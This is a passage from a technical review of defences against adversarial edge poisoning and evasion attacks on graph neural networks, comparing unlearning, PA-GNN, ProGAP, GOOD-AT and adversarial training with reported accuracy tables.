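Kolipaka and colleagues also report that earlier graph unlearning methods fail even when given the entire manipulated set. The simplest of these, UtU, removes the known edges when the model makes predictions but leaves the parameters unchanged, so it can't repair the damage that poisoning did to them. MEGU and SCRUB change the parameters but keep predictions on the remaining data close to those of the original model. Since that model learned from the attacked graph, they may preserve the errors they should remove.

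For edges, the claim is slightly too strong. In the December 2024 version, Kolipaka and colleagues name GNNDelete as an exception. GNNDelete keeps the original parameters and adds a trainable operator after each layer, which makes the model's predictions for the deleted edges look random. It recovered some of the accuracy on the attacked classes but reduced accuracy on the others. Kolipaka and colleagues cite losses of up to 24.7 percentage points on those other classes, but that figure comes from the label attack. The largest loss in the edge tests was 11.5 points. In *Towards effective edge unlearning*, Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that GNNDelete's use of random samples is not the best way to cancel an edge's influence, and they propose an alternative.

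The final version of the paper reports each method's side effects in the edge experiments. The first row of this table shows the attacked model's accuracy on the classes that the attacker did not target. The other rows show the change from that accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the different shares of adversarial edges identified.

| Model or method | CS | Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked model (%) | 90.6 | 61.2 |
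| Oracle | -0.1 | -0.7 |
| Retraining | -1.4 | -2.4 |
| Cognac | -1.4 | -4.5 |
| GNNDelete | -6.0 | -10.9 |
| GIF | -1.6 | -4.2 |
| MEGU | -0.5 | 0.0 |
| UtU | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCRUB | -0.9 | 0.0 |

"Cora" here is probably CoraFull, since a GCN does much better than 61% on the seven-class Cora. The zeros are only weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that barely changes the model has few side effects. Cognac's loss of 4.5 points is a real drawback, and it may explain part of the gain on the attacked classes. A model can score better on two classes by assigning more nodes to them, which lowers its accuracy on the others. Kolipaka and colleagues also tested Cognac's components on Cora, but they do not name the attack used. In that test, accuracy on the attacked classes rose to 75.5%, above the oracle's 71.1%, while accuracy on the others fell from 60.6% to 56.6%.

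Two simple methods matched full retraining in some tests. One was to continue training the attacked model on the data without the known manipulations, and the other was gradient ascent and descent without the contrastive step. A defender who knows only some of the adversarial edges should probably try further training first, since it needs no special method.

All these results depend on generous tuning. For each combination of attack, dataset, method and share of adversarial edges identified, Kolipaka and colleagues ran 100 trials and kept the settings with the best average accuracy on the attacked and unattacked classes, measured on validation nodes. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is fair. But a deployed defender can tune this way only after working out which classes the attacker targeted.

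### Is the known subset representative?

Kolipaka and colleagues require the known subset of adversarial edges to be representative, and their edge attack makes this condition easy to meet. Every adversarial edge is a random link between the same two classes, so the edges are similar. They also chose attacks that aren't designed to avoid detection, to do as much damage as possible and give the unlearning methods a lot to repair.

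On a real platform, the defender finds the easiest edges first. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 edges, of which 800 link obviously dissimilar nodes and 200 are well disguised. If the defender finds 10% of the obvious edges and 0.5% of the disguised ones, they know 81 edges, or 8% of the attack, which is more than Cognac's 5%. But only one of those 81 edges is disguised, although disguised edges make up a fifth of the attack.

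Cognac has no good way to make up for this. It searches for affected nodes one link out per model layer, so with a two-layer GCN it covers only nodes within two links of a known edge's endpoints. If all the known edges are in one part of the graph, the contrastive step never selects a node in another part. Changes to the shared parameters may correct some of the damage there, but this is least likely when the hidden edges confuse a different pair of classes than the known ones do.

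An attacker who expects corrective unlearning could exploit this by planting conspicuous edges between two unimportant classes and hiding the edges meant for the real attack. The defender would then have a long list of decoys. Kolipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee success against adaptive attacks.

Cognac also assumes that every edge on the list is adversarial. If the list came from the previous section's 90%/5% detector, at a base rate of 1%, Cognac would put the endpoints of thousands of genuine edges into $V_f$ and push many genuine neighbours apart.

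A defender could get a correct and representative list by having people check edges chosen at random. Finding 5% of the adversarial edges this way would, on average, require checking 5% of all edges, however many are adversarial. In a graph of 100,000 edges, that is 5,000 checks, which would take about 17 hours if each took 12 seconds, the time Tuenti's analysts needed to check an account. With ten million edges, it would take nearly 1,700 hours.

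Checking only the edges that the detector flags is much faster. At 15% precision, about 325 checks would yield 50 adversarial edges, 5% of the 1,000 in the smaller graph, in just over an hour. But the list would contain only the kinds of adversarial edges that the detector can recognise. A smaller random sample of 1,000 edges could show how serious this bias is. About ten of the edges would be adversarial, and if the detector had missed most of them, the defender would know not to rely on its list.

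## Can attacks simulated on other, clean graphs replace the missing labels?

A defender who lacks labels for adversarial edges can create some by running a published attack on another, clean graph and recording which edges the attack adds. This labels every edge in that graph correctly without manual checking. But the labels come from a different graph and from an attack the defender chose, so they help only if a model that learns to distrust the simulated edges also distrusts the real adversarial edges in the defender's own graph.

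Tang and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with PA-GNN (penalised aggregation GNN). Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also transfer robustness from one graph to another, using newer kinds of model.

### How PA-GNN works

PA-GNN is a graph attention network (GAT) with an extra term in its loss. The term compares the raw scores $e_{ij}$ of genuine and adversarial edges, before the softmax turns them into attention coefficients. With $E$ as the set of all edges in the attacked graph and $P$ as the adversarial ones, it is

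$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = -\min\Big(\eta,\; \operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j) \in E \setminus P} e_{ij} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j) \in P} e_{ij}\Big)$$

where both means run over all layers. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$, in which $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ is 1.

If the genuine edges have a mean score of 3 and the adversarial ones a mean of 1, the gap is 2 and the term equals -2. Training can lower the loss by widening the gap until it reaches $\eta$, after which the term stays constant. Tang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 100, so large that it hardly limits the gap.

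They also considered minimising the adversarial scores directly, but found that this made training unstable. A likely reason is that a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a model could reduce such a loss by lowering every score in the graph by the same amount, without changing any attention coefficient. Subtracting one mean from the other prevents this because equal shifts cancel.

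A smaller loophole remains because the means cover the whole graph, while the softmax compares only the neighbours of one node. A model could widen the gap by giving low scores to all the edges of nodes that attract many adversarial edges. The adversarial edges would then keep much the same share of the weight within each of those neighbourhoods.

The defender can't compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ on the poisoned graph, where $P$ is unknown. PA-GNN therefore uses it only on the clean graphs, in the following procedure:

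1. Attack each clean graph $G_i$ with Metattack and record the added edges as $P_i$.
2. Split the labelled nodes of each $G_i$ at random into two halves, a support set and a query set.
3. Starting from the shared parameters $\theta$, take a few gradient steps on the support set of $G_i$ using the full loss. This gives parameters $\theta_i'$ adapted to that graph.
4. Measure the full loss of each $\theta_i'$ on the query set of $G_i$, add up the losses and change $\theta$ to reduce the sum.
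5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training stops, then fine-tune $\theta$ on the poisoned graph with $\mathcal{L}_c$ alone.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In ordinary pre-training, the aim would be a $\theta$ that already does well on the clean graphs. Here the aim is a $\theta$ that does well after a few further steps of training on any one of them:

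$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the full loss on graph $G_i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The formula shows one step, but the experiments used five. Tang and colleagues hoped that a model fine-tuned from this starting point on a new graph would still give adversarial edges low weight.

In the practice runs in step 3, the model adapts to each clean graph with the penalty, but in step 5 it adapts to the poisoned graph without it. This difference matters because training never tests whether the model still limits the influence of adversarial edges after fine-tuning on labels alone. Only the experiments can show whether it does.

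### Results under Metattack

Tang and colleagues tested PA-GNN on four datasets. They cut two of these, the citation network Pubmed and a Reddit network of discussion threads linked by shared commenters, into five separate pieces each. They attacked one piece of each network and used the other four as clean graphs. The Pubmed pieces had about 1,060 nodes each and the Reddit pieces about 3,180.

The other two datasets come from the review site Yelp and have one graph per city. The nodes are businesses and other places, an edge connects two places reviewed by the same person, and the task is to tell restaurants from everything else. In Yelp-Small, the defender has clean graphs of Madison, Mississauga and Glendale and must classify places in a poisoned graph of Cleveland. In Yelp-Large, the clean cities are Charlotte and Phoenix and the poisoned one is Toronto.

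The training set held 10% of each poisoned graph's nodes, the validation set 20% and the test set 70%. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, without an attack and after a Metattack with a budget of 30% of the edges. The "best other" column shows the most accurate of the five competing models (GCN, GAT and three earlier defences).

| Dataset | GCN, no attack | PA-GNN, no attack | GCN, 30% | Best other, 30% | PA-GNN, 30% |
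|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 77.81 | 82.92 | 67.13 | 73.65 | 75.47 |
| Reddit | 96.33 | 95.80 | 80.92 | 81.27 | 84.45 |
| Yelp-Small | 87.27 | 86.53 | 68.55 | 73.30 | 76.20 |
| Yelp-Large | 84.21 | 84.98 | 78.64 | 79.22 | 81.48 |

PA-GNN was the most accurate model in 20 of the 21 attacked settings. The exception was Reddit under a 5% attack, where deleting edges between dissimilar nodes worked slightly better. Under 30% attacks, PA-GNN beat the best other model by only 1.8 to 3.2 points. Its lead can be much larger at low attack rates. On Yelp-Small, a 5% attack reduced GCN's accuracy by 12.7 points and PA-GNN's by 0.2.

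On Pubmed, PA-GNN beat GCN by five points before any attack. The labels in the clean graphs can explain that lead, whereas filtering adversarial edges can't, because there were none to filter. PA-GNN saw the classes of 40% of the nodes in each of the four clean pieces, about 1,700 nodes in all, while the competing models had only the 106 or so training nodes in the target piece. These extra labels, sixteen times as many as in the target piece, cover the same three classes, so they should help a model whether or not it learns anything about attacks. At the 30% attack level, PA-GNN's lead over GCN had grown to 8.3 points, so only about three of those points are a gain in robustness.

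Accuracy lost under attack is a fairer measure. On Pubmed and Reddit, PA-GNN lost 7.5 and 11.4 points at the 30% budget. A plain GAT, which has the same kind of attention but no penalty and no clean graphs, lost 8.8 and 12.5, so PA-GNN was only slightly more robust. The difference was larger on the two Yelp datasets, where PA-GNN lost 10.3 and 3.5 points and GAT lost 15.6 and 6.9. This is encouraging because the clean Yelp graphs came from separate cities, which is much closer to a defender's situation than using four pieces of the graph under attack.

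### What do the simulated labels contribute?

Tang and colleagues trained four variants of PA-GNN on Reddit to separate the effect of the simulated labels from that of the extra data. The first sets $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the penalty and therefore any use of the edge labels. The second keeps the penalty but replaces meta-learning with ordinary pre-training on the clean graphs and their attacked versions. The third also includes the poisoned graph in that joint training. The fourth uses no clean graphs. It attacks the poisoned graph a second time and treats the newly added edges as adversarial and all the others as genuine.

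| Model | No attack | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 96.33 | 89.26 | 85.55 | 80.92 |
| PA-GNN | 95.80 | 92.16 | 88.44 | 84.45 |
| No penalty | 95.25 | 90.45 | 86.66 | 81.53 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 96.72 | 89.79 | 85.41 | 82.14 |
| Joint training with the target | 96.63 | 88.62 | 84.65 | 81.20 |
| Second attack on the target | 77.11 | 71.18 | 64.86 | 61.08 |

The "no penalty" row is the most useful comparison because that model had the same clean graphs and node labels as PA-GNN. Across the attack rates, the edge labels added 1.7 to 2.9 points, which is most of PA-GNN's 2.5 to 3.5 point lead over GCN.

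The edge labels produced a gain that large only when combined with meta-learning. With ordinary pre-training, the penalised model was never more than 1.2 points ahead of GCN, and at 20% it was slightly behind. Meta-learning without the penalty gave at most 1.5 points. In Tang and colleagues' own figures, it scored 81.53% at 30%, below the 82.14% for ordinary pre-training, although they write that it always beats ordinary pre-training on attacked graphs.

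The second-attack variant did very badly. Tang and colleagues say this is because it treats the original adversarial edges as genuine. That can't be the main reason, because the variant scored only 77.11% with no first attack, when all its labels were correct. Its score was 16 points lower under the 30% attack, about the same drop as GCN's. Most of the damage must come from something else in the setup, perhaps having to learn everything from one small, heavily attacked graph. The result is therefore weak evidence against detectors trained on the defender's own graph, which the next section covers.

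Tang and colleagues also measured the raw attention scores on the poisoned graph after fine-tuning. Without the penalty, genuine edges had a mean score of 12.63 and adversarial edges 12.80, so the model gave slightly more attention to the adversarial ones. With the penalty, the means were 4.76 and 3.86, which reversed the order even though the model was given no edge labels from that graph. This is the most direct evidence that the learned tendency to give adversarial edges less attention transfers.

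The gap is only 0.90, however, when $\eta$ allowed up to 100. The nine-neighbour example shows what a gap of this size can do. If all genuine edges have one score and all adversarial edges a score 0.90 lower, each genuine neighbour gets $e^{0.90} \approx 2.46$ times the weight of an adversarial one. The five adversarial edges then hold

$$w = \frac{5}{5 + 4 \times 2.46} \approx 0.34$$

of the weight, and the outcome $1 - 2w$ is +0.33, so the model is right. Any gap above 0.22 would have been enough to save this node. But the attacker can still win by adding ten edges instead of five, and a real model has no such uniform gap. The scores in PA-GNN range widely, from about 0 to 15 in the plots, so many adversarial edges probably score higher than many genuine ones. Some of the 0.90 may also reflect differences between neighbourhoods, which the softmax ignores.

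### Are there similar graphs, and are they clean?

PA-GNN needs other graphs that resemble the one under attack. Tang and colleagues think such graphs are usually available. Their examples are Yelp and Foursquare, which have similar networks of reviewed places, and Facebook and Twitter. Competing companies are unlikely to share their graphs, so a company's own graphs of other cities or countries seem a more practical source. In the experiments, all the graphs in a dataset had the same classes and kind of node features. A defender who borrowed a graph from elsewhere would first have to compute its features in the same way as the attacked graph's.

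The graphs assumed to be clean must also contain no adversarial edges. If they contain any, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ treats those edges as genuine, and training raises their scores. A few such edges probably do little harm. If 100 of a graph's 10,000 edges are adversarial, they are only 1% of the edges averaged in the genuine mean, and the model can still learn to give the simulated edges low scores. The danger is greater when the real adversarial edges look different from the simulated ones, because the only training examples of the real attack would then be labeled genuine.

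This could easily happen on a single platform, since someone who sells fake reviews in Toronto may also sell them in Phoenix. In the Pubmed and Reddit tests, the defender knows that the attacker changed only one of the five pieces of a network, but a deployed defender would have no obvious way to know that.

### Does the simulated attack resemble the real one?

In the results so far, Metattack produced both the training labels and the test attack, as if the defender had correctly guessed the attacker's method. Tang and colleagues address this with two more tests, in which PA-GNN still trained on Metattack but faced other attacks.

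The first test used Nettack, the targeted attack. On Reddit, PA-GNN classified 79.57% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 74.75% for the next best method, RGCN, a defence that represents each node as a Gaussian distribution. On Yelp-Large the figures were 82.28% and 77.01%. These leads of about five points are larger than those under the 30% Metattack. In the second test, on Pubmed and Yelp-Small, the attack picked random pairs of nodes and added an edge between them if there was none, or deleted the edge if there was one. PA-GNN again did best at every attack rate, up to the highest, at which the number of changes equalled the number of edges in the graph. Tang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on the particular attack used in training.

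The tests support a weaker conclusion, because a model that had learned only to treat edges between unlike nodes as suspect would pass all three. Nettack and Metattack, which come from the same research group, both tend to link nodes of different classes. Random additions do too. If Pubmed's three classes were equally large, two random papers would belong to different classes two-thirds of the time. The tests changed the attack algorithm but kept this pattern, and an attacker who knows about it can avoid it.

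A model might also learn other patterns specific to simulated attacks. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots where GraD, an improved version of Metattack, adds edges on Cora and Citeseer. The added edges joined two nodes with few neighbours much more often than genuine edges did. A detector trained on GraD could therefore learn to flag poorly connected nodes. That would not have helped find the worst offenders at Tuenti, which had far more friends than the average user.

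Real attackers also can't add edges one at a time wherever they like. In the Yelp graphs, an edge connects two places reviewed by the same person, so a fake reviewer who reviews ten places creates 45 edges at once, one for each pair. The reviews also change the places' features, which Tang and colleagues compute from the words in all of each place's reviews. Metattack, as they use it, adds separate edges and doesn't change the features. The simulation would be more realistic if it added fake reviewers and derived the edges from their reviews. A platform's record of past takedowns could show how many places such reviewers usually review, even if it is far too short to train on.

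Another way to reduce the mismatch is to vary the simulated attack during training. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) trains the defence and the simulated attack against each other. Its method, AGP, keeps the parameters of a pre-trained GNN fixed and learns a graph prompt, a small set of extra numbers that adapts the model's input to a new task. During training, AGP repeatedly searches for the changes to features and edges that most increase the loss, then adjusts the prompt to reduce the loss under those changes. The simulated attack therefore changes as the defence improves, whereas PA-GNN runs Metattack once and keeps the same edges throughout. But AGP simulates its attacks on the defender's own graph, which may already contain real ones, and it trains only against the worst changes its search can find among those it allows.

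### Transferring a detector instead of an attention model

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ProGAP, the closest successor to PA-GNN. ProGAP also learns from simulated attacks on a clean graph, but it deletes suspicious edges, while PA-GNN gives them less weight.

ProGAP attacks a source graph with PGD and trains an edge detector to tell the added edges from the original ones. The detector combines the cosine similarity of the two nodes' raw features with a score that a small neural network computes from their features and GCN representations. Xue and colleagues then freeze the detector and learn only a classifier and two prompts on the target graph. One prompt is added to the features of nodes in poorly connected neighbourhoods, and the other to the features of nodes in neighbourhoods where adjacent nodes are dissimilar. The prompts shift the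 inputs so that the frozen detector works on a graph it wasn't trained on.

ProGAP's experiments test both of PA-GNN's main assumptions more severely. ProGAP was trained on PGD attacks and tested against Metattack, GraD and an attack based on the data distribution. Two of its three source graphs, Computers and Photo, are product graphs, while the targets were citation networks. On CoraML, a version of Cora, GraD with a 50% budget reduced a GCN's accuracy to 29.75%. The best competing defence reached 72.29%, while ProGAP reached 75.94% with a detector trained on PubMed, another citation network, and 78.51% and 76.98% with detectors trained on the two product graphs. The source graph therefore did not need to cover a similar subject to the target, and defenders may have a wider choice of source graphs than Tang and colleagues assumed.

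Xue and colleagues report that ProGAP did best in 22 of 28 settings. Four of these had no attack, and seven were on PubMed, which was also one of the source graphs. On the three unattacked graphs with an available GCN score, ProGAP's accuracy ranged from 2.5 points below the GCN's to 1.4 points above, so false removals did fairly little harm.

Simulated labels seem to matter more to ProGAP than to PA-GNN. When Xue and colleagues removed the neural network from the detector and kept only cosine similarity, accuracy on Cora under a 25% Metattack fell from 77.41% to 62.83%. Cosine similarity needs no examples of attacks, so nearly 15 points depended on the part of the detector trained on simulated edges. Accuracy fell almost as much when they removed cosine similarity instead, which suggests that the network learned more than another measure of feature similarity.

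*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from simulated attacks. Its method also adapts a frozen model with prompts, using a separate prompt for each of three kinds of node: those with few neighbours, those dissimilar to their neighbours, and those with an edge flagged by a detector trained on simulated attacks. Across eight tests on Cora and Citeseer, removing only the detector's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average, though accuracy rose in one test. Removing only the prompt for nodes dissimilar to their neighbours, which needs no simulated attack, lowered it by 2.4 points on average.

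The two results are compatible, because ProGAP uses its detector to delete edges, while GPromptShield uses its detector only to decide which nodes need help and has two other filters that may find many of the same nodes. They show that the value of simulated labels depends on what else the defence can use. Song and colleagues also tried a simpler strategy without filters, which trains a small network on node features alone and adds that network's most confident predictions to the training labels. It often did better than the prompts with filters. On Cora under a 25% Metattack, for example, it reached 68.30% and the prompts reached 62.49%, both with the same pre-trained model.

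### Transfer without simulated attacks

Another option is to learn what a clean graph looks like and remove whatever doesn't fit, so the defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's method. A diffusion model by He and colleagues does this. Training gradually deletes edges from the clean Cora graph until none remain, and the model learns to put them back. On an attacked graph, the model rebuilds the edges step by step and keeps only those that the attacked graph also contains. A final step removes some edges between dissimilar nodes. The rebuilding uses the number of neighbours each node has but ignores node features, which in Cora are words, so the same model can run on a graph with entirely different features.

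He et al. applied the Cora model to Pubmed without retraining it. After five Nettack changes per target node, it reached 86.94% accuracy on the targets, compared with 65.81% for a GCN. But this was in its mode for targeted attacks, which deletes and rebuilds only the target nodes' edges, so the defender must know which nodes the attacker chose, and defenders rarely do. The general mode, which doesn't need a list of targets, reached 77.42%. Deleting edges between papers with few words in common gave 83.53%. In this test, knowing the normal pattern of connections helped even without the list, but less than a basic feature filter did.

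Graph foundation models take transfer further by training one model on several graphs from different fields, and some are also designed to be robust. *Multi-Domain Graph Foundation Models* (2025) presents MDGFM, which aligns the connection patterns of its source graphs during training. Under Metattack, it stayed more accurate than other models trained on several graphs. Its accuracy on a new graph was 40.77% with all its sources and between 39.66% and 42.68% when some were left out. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so MDGFM, like ProGAP, doesn't seem to need a particular source. *SA2GFM* (2025) reports an average gain of 5.1% over MDGFM under both random and targeted attacks when the training and test graphs come from different fields. Neither comparison shows how much of the robustness comes from the other graphs rather than the model's design.

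Weaknesses can transfer between graphs as well. Kumar and Mishra's *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) examines six public foundation models, none trained to be robust, that convert every graph into one common representation before making predictions. In one experiment, Kumar and Mishra computed a single disturbance of a text representation on Cora and applied it unchanged to PubMed. A disturbance that used the whole representation eliminated 6% of the correct predictions on PubMed, no more than random noise did. One confined to sixteen directions that the graphs had in common eliminated 22%. They changed the representation directly, which an attacker who can only add edges may not be able to do.

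The same sharing could help an attacker against PA-GNN or ProGAP. Metattack and PGD are public, and so are most of the graphs in these experiments. An attacker who obtains the defender's clean graphs, or similar ones, can train a copy of the defence, then add to the real graph only the edges that the copy does not flag as suspicious.

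## Can a trained detector or a language model label the edges?

PA-GNN and ProGAP simulate attacks on other graphs because the defender's own graph may already contain adversarial edges. A defender with a clean copy of that graph can attack the copy instead, so that the simulated edges come from the graph they need to protect. If the nodes have text, such as paper abstracts, the defender can also ask a language model whether two linked nodes are related.

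### How GOOD-AT trains its detectors

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, attack a clean graph repeatedly and train a small classifier on each result. Their method, GOOD-AT, treats adversarial edges as out-of-distribution, which means that they come from a different source than the edges the model normally sees. It works as follows:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and freeze its parameters.
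2. Attack the clean graph with PGD.
3. Describe each edge by the GCN's representations of its two endpoints in the attacked graph, together with the endpoints' raw features.
4. Train a small neural network, the detector, to tell the original edges (normal) from the added ones (out-of-distribution).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $K$ detectors. PGD samples its changes at random, so each detector learns from a different attack.
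6. When a possibly attacked version of the graph arrives, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, and classify the nodes with the frozen GCN.

Step 3 uses the raw features as a safeguard, because an attack on a node's neighbourhood distorts the node's GCN representation but not its features.

If $f_k(e)$ is the score that detector $k$ gives to edge $e$, and $t$ is the threshold for flagging, GOOD-AT deletes the edge when

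$$\max_{k=1,\dots,K} f_k(e) > t$$

### What does the any-detector rule cost?

Letting any one detector delete an edge helps to catch adversarial edges that the others miss. If each detector independently caught half of them, five detectors would together catch 97%. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose each detector flags 1% of genuine edges, independently of the others. A genuine edge then survives all $K$ detectors with probability $0.99^K$, and 20 detectors flag

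$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of the genuine edges, or about 920 of the 5,069 edges in the version of Cora that Li and colleagues use. At a base rate of 1%, only about 5% of the flagged edges would be adversarial, even if the detectors caught every one. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, each of the 20 detectors would need a rate of 0.05%.

The next table sets this calculation beside GOOD-AT's measured accuracy on Cora.

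| Detectors ($K$) | Genuine edges flagged at 1% each, if independent (%) | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, 15% PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 84.51 | 73.39 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 84.83 | 75.40 |
| 15 | 14.0 | 84.87 | 76.36 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 85.31 | 76.81 |

Accuracy without an attack rose slightly with more detectors, so false removals probably did not nearly quadruple. The detectors are far from independent because they share one GCN and one set of genuine edges, and when several wrongly flag the same edge, only one edge is lost. Every detector was also trained to label the edges of this unattacked graph as genuine. Genuine edges that appear after training, as they do every day on a social network, could be wrongly removed more often.

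Li and colleagues searched over the four values of $K$ in the table and six thresholds between 0.2 and 0.9, and chose the settings that performed best on validation nodes. They don't report the thresholds they chose or the share of genuine edges that GOOD-AT actually deleted.

### Results against transfer attacks

A PGD attack on an undefended GCN reduces the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 66.4% at a 15% budget. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.6% for GOOD-AT in one set of results and 76.8% in another (shown in the table above). The paper does not explain the difference, but both figures are at least ten points above the GCN's.

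PGD is also the attack that the detectors trained on. A more varied test uses the adaptive attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed for other defences, which are transfer attacks when used against GOOD-AT. Li and colleagues score each model based on the area between its accuracy curve, for budgets up to 15%, and the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges. A score of 0 means the graph gave no benefit over that network, and 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every budget. A GCN that lost no accuracy under attack would score 0.61 on Cora and 0.22 on Citeseer.

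On Cora, GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 against attacks designed for eight models. GNNGuard's scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.57 and the undefended GCN's from 0.32 to 0.58. GOOD-AT did best against every attack except the one aimed at a low-rank defence, which barely lowered most other models' scores. Its advantage was smaller on Citeseer, where it scored 0.10 against the attack designed for a plain GCN and three older defences scored 0.09.

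Li and colleagues also tried two more gradient-based attacks, and GOOD-AT stayed above 82% on Cora at the 15% budget. They suggest that different attack methods produce similar edges because an attacker can only add or remove whole edges, which leaves far fewer options than changing the pixels of an image. If the tested attacks are similar, these results are weaker evidence that GOOD-AT would withstand a different method, and it does lose accuracy when the attacker can consult its detectors.

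### The need for a clean graph

GOOD-AT can't be trained as described if the attacker changed the graph before training, because the GCN would learn from adversarial edges and the detectors would treat them as normal. It therefore defends against evasion.

Its main tests make even evasion attacks too easy to defend against, because the defender trains on the clean graph and the attacker then changes that same graph. The defender could subtract one version from the other and would need no detector. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show this formally in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* by constructing a defence that stores the clean graph and substitutes it for whatever graph arrives later. This defence is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy, but it also ignores every genuine change. They argue that a fair test must include nodes the model never saw during training.

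To test GOOD-AT on unseen nodes, Li and colleagues removed 10% of the nodes before training, attacked the remaining graph to train the detectors, and then put the removed nodes back and attacked them. At a 10% budget on Cora, the GCN classified 59.3% of these nodes correctly, the best older defence 70.3% and GOOD-AT 76.0%. On Citeseer the figures were 49.8%, 62.3% and 69.2%. These are the most convincing results for GOOD-AT, since the detectors had never seen the clean versions of the edges they had to judge. However, the smallest budget was 2.5%, so the test doesn't show how many nodes GOOD-AT would misclassify if new nodes arrived without an attack.

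For poisoning attacks, Li and colleagues use a different defence, which needs neither a clean graph nor a detector and relies on where the attacks put their edges. In clean Cora, 18% of edges join a training node to a test node, compared with 94% of the changes Metattack makes at a 5% budget. The training set is small, so concentrating the changes around it distorts what the model learns more than spreading them would.

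Like the simpler strategy that Song and colleagues tried, the defence uses a network trained only on node features to predict labels for the test nodes, called pseudo-labels. It then cuts every edge between training and test nodes and trains a GNN with the pseudo-labels, using the test nodes' own neighbourhoods. Training on predicted labels is called self-training.

The cut is a crude edge detector with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 18%. At this budget, only about one in five edges it deletes is adversarial. But the defence worked well against transfer attacks, scoring 0.45 to 0.47 on Cora, where the GCN mostly scored 0.11 to 0.20. On Citeseer it scored 0.24 to 0.27, more than a GCN would score if the attack did no damage. Part of that gain must come from the extra pseudo-labels rather than from removing adversarial edges. An attacker who knows about the cut can place edges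 between test nodes, though this weakens the attack.

### Does adversarial training teach wrong labels?

Adversarial training, which AGP applies to graph prompts, uses simulated attacks without a detector. For a whole GNN, the defender keeps the original labels and solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{A} \in \Phi(A)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X), y\big)$$

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that work well for images, but early results on graphs were disappointing. Li and colleagues built GOOD-AT as an alternative because they think adversarial training teaches GNNs the wrong labels. A small change to an image leaves its content the same, so the original label is still correct. In a graph, the usual budget limits only the total number of changes, so an attack can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Li and colleagues argue that the node's features and new neighbours may then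 fit another class better, but the GNN is still trained to predict the old label.

Gosch and colleagues had already shown how loose the usual attack budgets are. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, and the average paper has 5.68 neighbours, so an attacker could replace the neighbourhoods of well over a hundred papers.

Whether the old label is wrong depends on what the label means. Adding fake citations to a genetics paper doesn't change its topic, so its old label is still correct. But a genuine paper with the same neighbours would usually have a different topic, so the model is trained on conflicting examples and can reconcile them only by relying less on neighbours. If the label describes a node's links, such as its membership of a community, Li and colleagues' argument is stronger, because new links can change the correct label.

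Gosch and colleagues, whose paper came out before GOOD-AT, conclude that adversarial training can work on graphs and that earlier studies had set it up badly. They re-examined *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, which combined adversarial training with self-training. With a GCN on Cora, most of the robustness came from the self-training, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust. The pseudo-labels used in self-training came from a model that had seen the clean graph, so they passed information about the clean test nodes into training.

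They make three changes. They test on unseen nodes, limit the number of changes at each node as well as in total, and replace the GCN with a model that can learn how much to rely on neighbours:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k L^k H\right)$$

$H$ is the result of processing each node's features separately, and $L$ is a rescaled adjacency matrix, so $L^k H$ brings in information along paths of $k$ links. If all the weight is on $\gamma_0$, the model ignores the graph, while weight on larger $k$ brings in more distant nodes. Because the weights $\gamma_k$ are learned, adversarial training can adjust them to best withstand the simulated attacks, which a GCN's fixed formula doesn't allow. On Cora-ML with unseen test nodes, Gosch and colleagues report a fourfold gain in robustness over standard training, measured by the accuracy lost to an attack.

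The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues accept that limits on each node or edge could feasibly prevent the problem they describe, and they cite Gosch and colleagues for noticing that the usual constraints are too loose. They chose detection because a defender who finds an adversarial edge can delete it, whereas noise in an image is mixed into every pixel. But the seven defences they compare against don't include the improved adversarial training, so their experiments can't show which approach is better.

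Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, do adversarial training by perturbing the hidden representations in every layer of a GNN instead of the graph itself. They show that changing the edges amounts to changing the first layer's output, so their method covers edge changes as a special case. However, their derivation only considers deleted edges, while attackers mostly add them. Like other forms of adversarial training, the method makes the model more robust but doesn't identify suspect edges.

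### Asking a language model about each edge

Most people could tell that a paper on smart power grids has little reason to cite one on hiding sound files in images. In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the language model GPT-4 to make this kind of judgement. Their method, LLM4RGNN, can defend against poisoning because it doesn't need a clean version of the defender's graph.

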